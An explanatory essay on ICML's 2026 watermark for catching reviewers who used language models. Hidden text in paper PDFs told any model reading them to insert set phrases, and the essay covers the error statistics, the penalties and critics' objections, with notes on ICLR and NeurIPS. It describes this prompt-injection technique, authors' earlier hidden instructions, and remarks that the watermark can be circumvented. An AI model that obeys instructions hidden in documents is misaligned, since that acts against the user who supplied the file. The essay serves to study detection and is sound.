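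This requirement addresses a weakness of ICML's Policy B, under which nobody can see what the reviewer thought before using the model. It also makes using a model more work, and ICLR encourages reviewers to skip the model and submit their unedited text. The obvious way to evade the requirement is to use a model without declaring it. ICLR says it may use detection tools, but as with ICML's ban, a reviewer who conceals their use of a model has less work to do than one who is honest about it.

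ICML does not appear to have announced a rule on language models for its 2027 reviewers as of early December 2026.

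## The watermark of March 2026 and the 497 rejected papers

On 18 March 2026, ICML's organisers announced that they had caught 506 reviewers using language models after agreeing to Policy A, which forbids it. They had desk-rejected 497 papers as a result. The organisers caught these reviewers by adding hidden text to each paper's PDF, instructing any language model that read the file to include two particular phrases in its review. They call this a watermark. ICML had said in July 2025 that hidden text was acceptable if its purpose was to detect reviewers' use of models.

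### How the test works

The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). One of its four authors, Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, was ICML's scientific integrity chair in 2026.

Organisers compile a long list of phrases and draw one at random for each paper. They hide an instruction in the paper's PDF to include that phrase in the review. A reviewer who reads the paper does not see the instruction, but one who gives the PDF to a model and pastes its answer into the review form will probably submit the phrase too. The organisers then search each review for the phrase assigned to that paper.

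Choosing the phrase at random protects people who write their own reviews. Software that looks for machine-like prose will repeatedly flag someone who happens to write like a chatbot. Human style also changes, partly because people now read so much text written by models. A random phrase has no connection with the reviewer or the paper, so a human review can contain it only by coincidence. Organisers can calculate the probability of that coincidence without assuming anything about how people write.

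A conference tests tens of thousands of reviews, so even a small risk per review could add up to several false accusations. Rao and colleagues therefore limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of wrongly flagging even one review among all those tested. If every review were human-written, this rate could be no higher than the sum of the separate risks:

family-wise error rate ≤ n₁/N + n₂/N + n₃/N + …

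Here N is the number of possible watermarks, and n₁, n₂ and so on are the number of them that each review happens to contain. The formula holds even if reviews resemble one another, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities.

The length of the list matters a lot. Rao and colleagues added 100 watermarked, model-written reviews to 28,028 unwatermarked reviews from ICLR 2024. They tried three kinds of watermark, with the test set to keep the family-wise error rate below 1%.

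| Watermark | Possible choices | Planted reviews caught |
|---|---|---|
| An invented citation (surname and year) | 109,989 | 100 of 100 |
| The opening words of the review | 1,200 | 4 of 100 |
| A rare technical term | 1,000 | 0 of 100 |

The test flagged none of the real reviews in any of the three versions. But the average real review contained almost five of the 1,000 technical terms, so flagging every match would have produced more than a hundred false accusations. To keep the risk of false accusations below 1%, the test had to exclude so many reviews and terms that it caught nothing.

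ICML drew two phrases for each paper from a list of 170,000, which gives about 14.4 billion possible pairs. A review had to contain both phrases to count as a match.

Suppose that each of the roughly 53,000 reviews written under Policy A happened to contain eight phrases from the list. Eight phrases make 28 of the 14.4 billion possible pairs, so the chance that a given review contains its assigned pair is about 1 in 500 million. The chance of at least one false match across all 53,000 reviews is then at most about 0.0001, which is also ICML's own figure for the family-wise error rate. With only one phrase per paper, the risk for each review would have been 8 in 170,000, and ICML could have expected to accuse two or three innocent reviewers. With two phrases, the total risk would be only about 1% even if every review contained 80 phrases from the list.

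This calculation covers only matches that occur by chance. A review would also match if the reviewer noticed the hidden instruction and quoted it. Agarwal and colleagues report that a person inspected every flagged review to rule this out.

### What ICML found and whom it punished

The test flagged 795 reviews. That is 1.5% of the reviews written under Policy A, a more relevant figure than ICML's description of about 1% of all reviews. The 506 people who wrote them were a little under 5% of the reviewers under that policy.

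ICML deleted the flagged reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the conference and deleted all their reviews, because the test had flagged more than half of them. The LessWrong post *AI's latest casualty peer review and how to prevent more* infers that these 51 reviewers had effectively outsourced their thinking to a chatbot. That is plausible, but the phrases show only that a model had read the paper and produced some of the text. The program chairs said they were not judging anyone's intentions or the quality of the reviews.

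The other 455 are harder to characterise. Reviewers had about five papers each, and in ICML's advance tests most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. A reviewer who pasted in five model-written reviews would very probably have had at least three flagged. Most of those caught had fewer than three flagged, which suggests they used a model for only some of their reviews or used it in different ways.

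ICML's heaviest penalty was to reject a submission if the author designated as its reciprocal reviewer wrote a flagged review. It rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because of flagged reviews by 398 reciprocal reviewers. Some of these papers already had a full set of reviews.

ICML initially attributed the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers. On 26 March, eight days after announcing the rejections, it clarified that 108 of them were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, which left 398. It published its error rate in the same update. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* incorrectly reported that ICML had caught about 2% of authors. The 2% refers to papers, and the 398 reviewers were about 0.5% of the conference's 76,159 authors.

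ICML could have imposed a much harsher penalty. Its *Peer-review Ethics* allows it to reject every submission by a reviewer who breaks the policy on language models, and this is explicitly not limited to reciprocal reviewers. Suppose a researcher is an author of six submissions and the reciprocal reviewer for one of them. If the researcher's review were flagged, ICML would reject only that one submission under the penalty it chose, although the ethics rules would have allowed it to reject all six.

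The narrower penalty has a clear rationale, though the chairs did not state it. Papers are reviewed partly in exchange for providing a reviewer, and the reviewers provided for these papers had broken the rules. But the penalty also treated similar conduct differently, since the 108 other reviewers lost their flagged reviews but no papers, even if they had submitted papers with someone else as the named reviewer.

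The enforcement also made more work for area chairs, who had to find replacements for deleted reviews. The conference chairs warned them that reviewers whose own papers had just been rejected might stop responding.

### Why the true figure is higher

The 1% is a minimum. The chairs wrote that the watermark might catch only "the most egregious and careless uses", in which a reviewer gives the PDF to a model and copies out the answer. They also said it was not difficult to circumvent and had been public knowledge for almost the entire reviewing period.

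Models that did not follow the instruction explain only a small part of the gap. If the test caught 80% of the reviews that people had copied straight from a model, there were about 1,000 such reviews, not just the 795 it detected. Yet 22.5% of Policy A reviewers in the July survey admitted to using a model. Many of them may have used it only to polish their own sentences, which the watermark was not designed to detect.

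ICML ran the same test on about 34,000 reviews written under Policy B. Kim and colleagues report that it flagged 2.9% of them, about twice the rate under Policy A. The ban may have discouraged some reviewers from copying text from a model, but people who wanted to use models were also more likely to choose Policy B. ICML punished nobody in this group. A match would have been weak grounds for punishment, because a reviewer could have given a model the paper to help understand it and then asked it to polish the review, both of which Policy B permits.

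The method may also be becoming less effective. Several respondents to the July survey praised the watermark but called it "already obsolete", because both reviewers and newer models could get around it. ICML's figure of over 80% cannot show whether models have become more resistant since the experiments by Rao and colleagues, because ICML's figure came from both newer models and a different kind of watermark. In those earlier experiments, models included the invented citation in an average of 98.6% of reviews under the most successful set-up.

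### Objections to the penalties

Shah said researchers had expressed "overwhelming support" for the watermark, and that he had hardly seen such strong support for anything in his years of working on peer review, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). He helped invent the method and ran it at ICML, so he is not a neutral judge of its reception, but it is easy to see why authors would welcome action against reviewers who paste in a chatbot's answer.

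The most serious objection is that the penalty also falls on co-authors. A student whose supervisor was the reciprocal reviewer could lose a paper because of a review the student never saw and could not have prevented. ICML can reply that the authors put this person forward as their reviewer, that the review form warned of the penalty, and that a rejected paper can go to another conference. The first point is weak when a junior author had no real say in the choice. Punishing only the reviewer would be fairer, and some survey respondents proposed multi-year bans on reviewing or submitting. But a submission ban would also affect future co-authors, and a reviewing ban might be welcome to someone who did not want to review.

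It is also unclear whether reviewers knew what they had agreed to. Marie Soulière, head of editorial ethics at the publisher Frontiers, said the case showed a community "in need of clear guidance on responsible AI use" (quoted in Library Learning Space, 2026). Her point applies better to Policy B, which has many grey areas, than to a rule that bans models outright. ICML also displayed each reviewer's policy in OpenReview and repeated it on every paper assigned to them. Still, 9.7% of reviewers in the July survey said they were unsure which policy they had worked under. This does not establish that they were confused at the time, because the survey took place two months after reviewing ended and some may have been reluctant to say.

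Another criticism, quoted in Briefly's *Major conference catches illicit AI use*, is that ICML's action would "only demotivate all the reviewers". The critic expected them to avoid options that ban AI, such as Policy A.

The system works as it should if the reviewers who leave Policy A are those who plan to use a model. But reviewers who would have kept to the ban may leave too, and ICML could not easily replace them. Authors required Policy A for 7,041 papers, which needed about 26,700 reviews at the conference's average of 3.8 per paper. The 2,726 reviewers who preferred Policy A could have written only about 14,300 of those at the average workload. Most of the rest had to come from people who had said they would accept either policy, and who could ask for Policy B next time.

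ICML limits this problem by requiring authors who demand Policy A to be willing to follow it themselves. The low error rate should also reassure reviewers who do not use models, if they trust ICML's calculation.

In an essay of 24 March, *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (2026), Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called the watermark a "sting operation" and the resulting rejections a farce. He argued that ICML's reviewing was already meaningless, because the conference in effect accepts a random fifth to a quarter of its submissions. In his view, each new rule makes reviewing more burdensome and mechanical, which makes people more inclined to hand it to a model. He also predicted that reviewers would check for watermarks the following year.

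Some of Recht's facts differ from ICML's. He wrote that there were over 33,000 submissions, while ICML counted 24,661, and that ICML had rejected all of an offender's papers. His main argument does not depend on either claim. The July survey partly supports his argument, since reviewers who admitted questionable uses of language models often blamed their workload, which a watermark does not reduce.

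Even if Recht is right about how arbitrary the decisions are, that doesn't mean ICML should have ignored the breaches. Many authors had asked for reviewers who would not use a model, and the reviewers who used one had agreed not to. The chairs defended the penalties on this basis, saying they were protecting the trust that peer review relies on. The watermark can support that trust without making the decisions more accurate.

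### Hidden prompts at NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS also put hidden instructions into the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026. Shah said he had shared ICML's methodology with the NeurIPS organisers. NeurIPS lets reviewers use chatbots for background research but forbids them to upload the papers they are reviewing, because this breaches confidentiality. The watermark is well suited to enforcing this rule, since a model normally has to receive the paper before it can follow the hidden instruction.

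Several reviewers noticed the text and complained on social media. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, wrote that a trap that presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". ICML's defence was that its reviewers had personally chosen or accepted a ban. NeurIPS cannot make quite the same defence, because it did not offer its reviewers two policies. However, its ban on uploading papers protects authors, who cannot see what happens to their unpublished work and have to trust the reviewer.

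Auer told The Transmitter that he initially rejected the first paper he was reviewing because he thought its authors had planted the instruction. He withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading a discussion of it on Reddit. The mistake was reasonable, since some authors had hidden instructions in their papers the year before, and Auer suspected that other reviewers had made it and never found out.

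The NeurIPS organisers said they were replying to every reviewer who had noticed the hidden text and telling them not to penalise the paper. This helps only if the organisers learn of the problem, from the reviewer or otherwise. ICML had told its reviewers to report suspected prompt injection and review the rest of the paper as normal. This protects authors better because reviewers do not have to work out who inserted the text.

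Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the version of her own paper that NeurIPS prepared for reviewers. She called the approach a "poor mechanism" that would not solve the larger problems of peer review, and said people blame reviewers too much because they are "the visible point of failure".

Her observation also raises a question about false accusations. The Transmitter's examples of the phrases include "The claims of the paper", which people could easily write in a review. If NeurIPS used the same few phrases in every paper, human reviewers would lose the protection that random choice gives them, and the number of false matches would depend on how often reviewers use those phrases anyway. NeurIPS may have varied the phrases between papers or required several to appear together. Its organisers declined to discuss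 the details, saying that doing so would make the method less effective.
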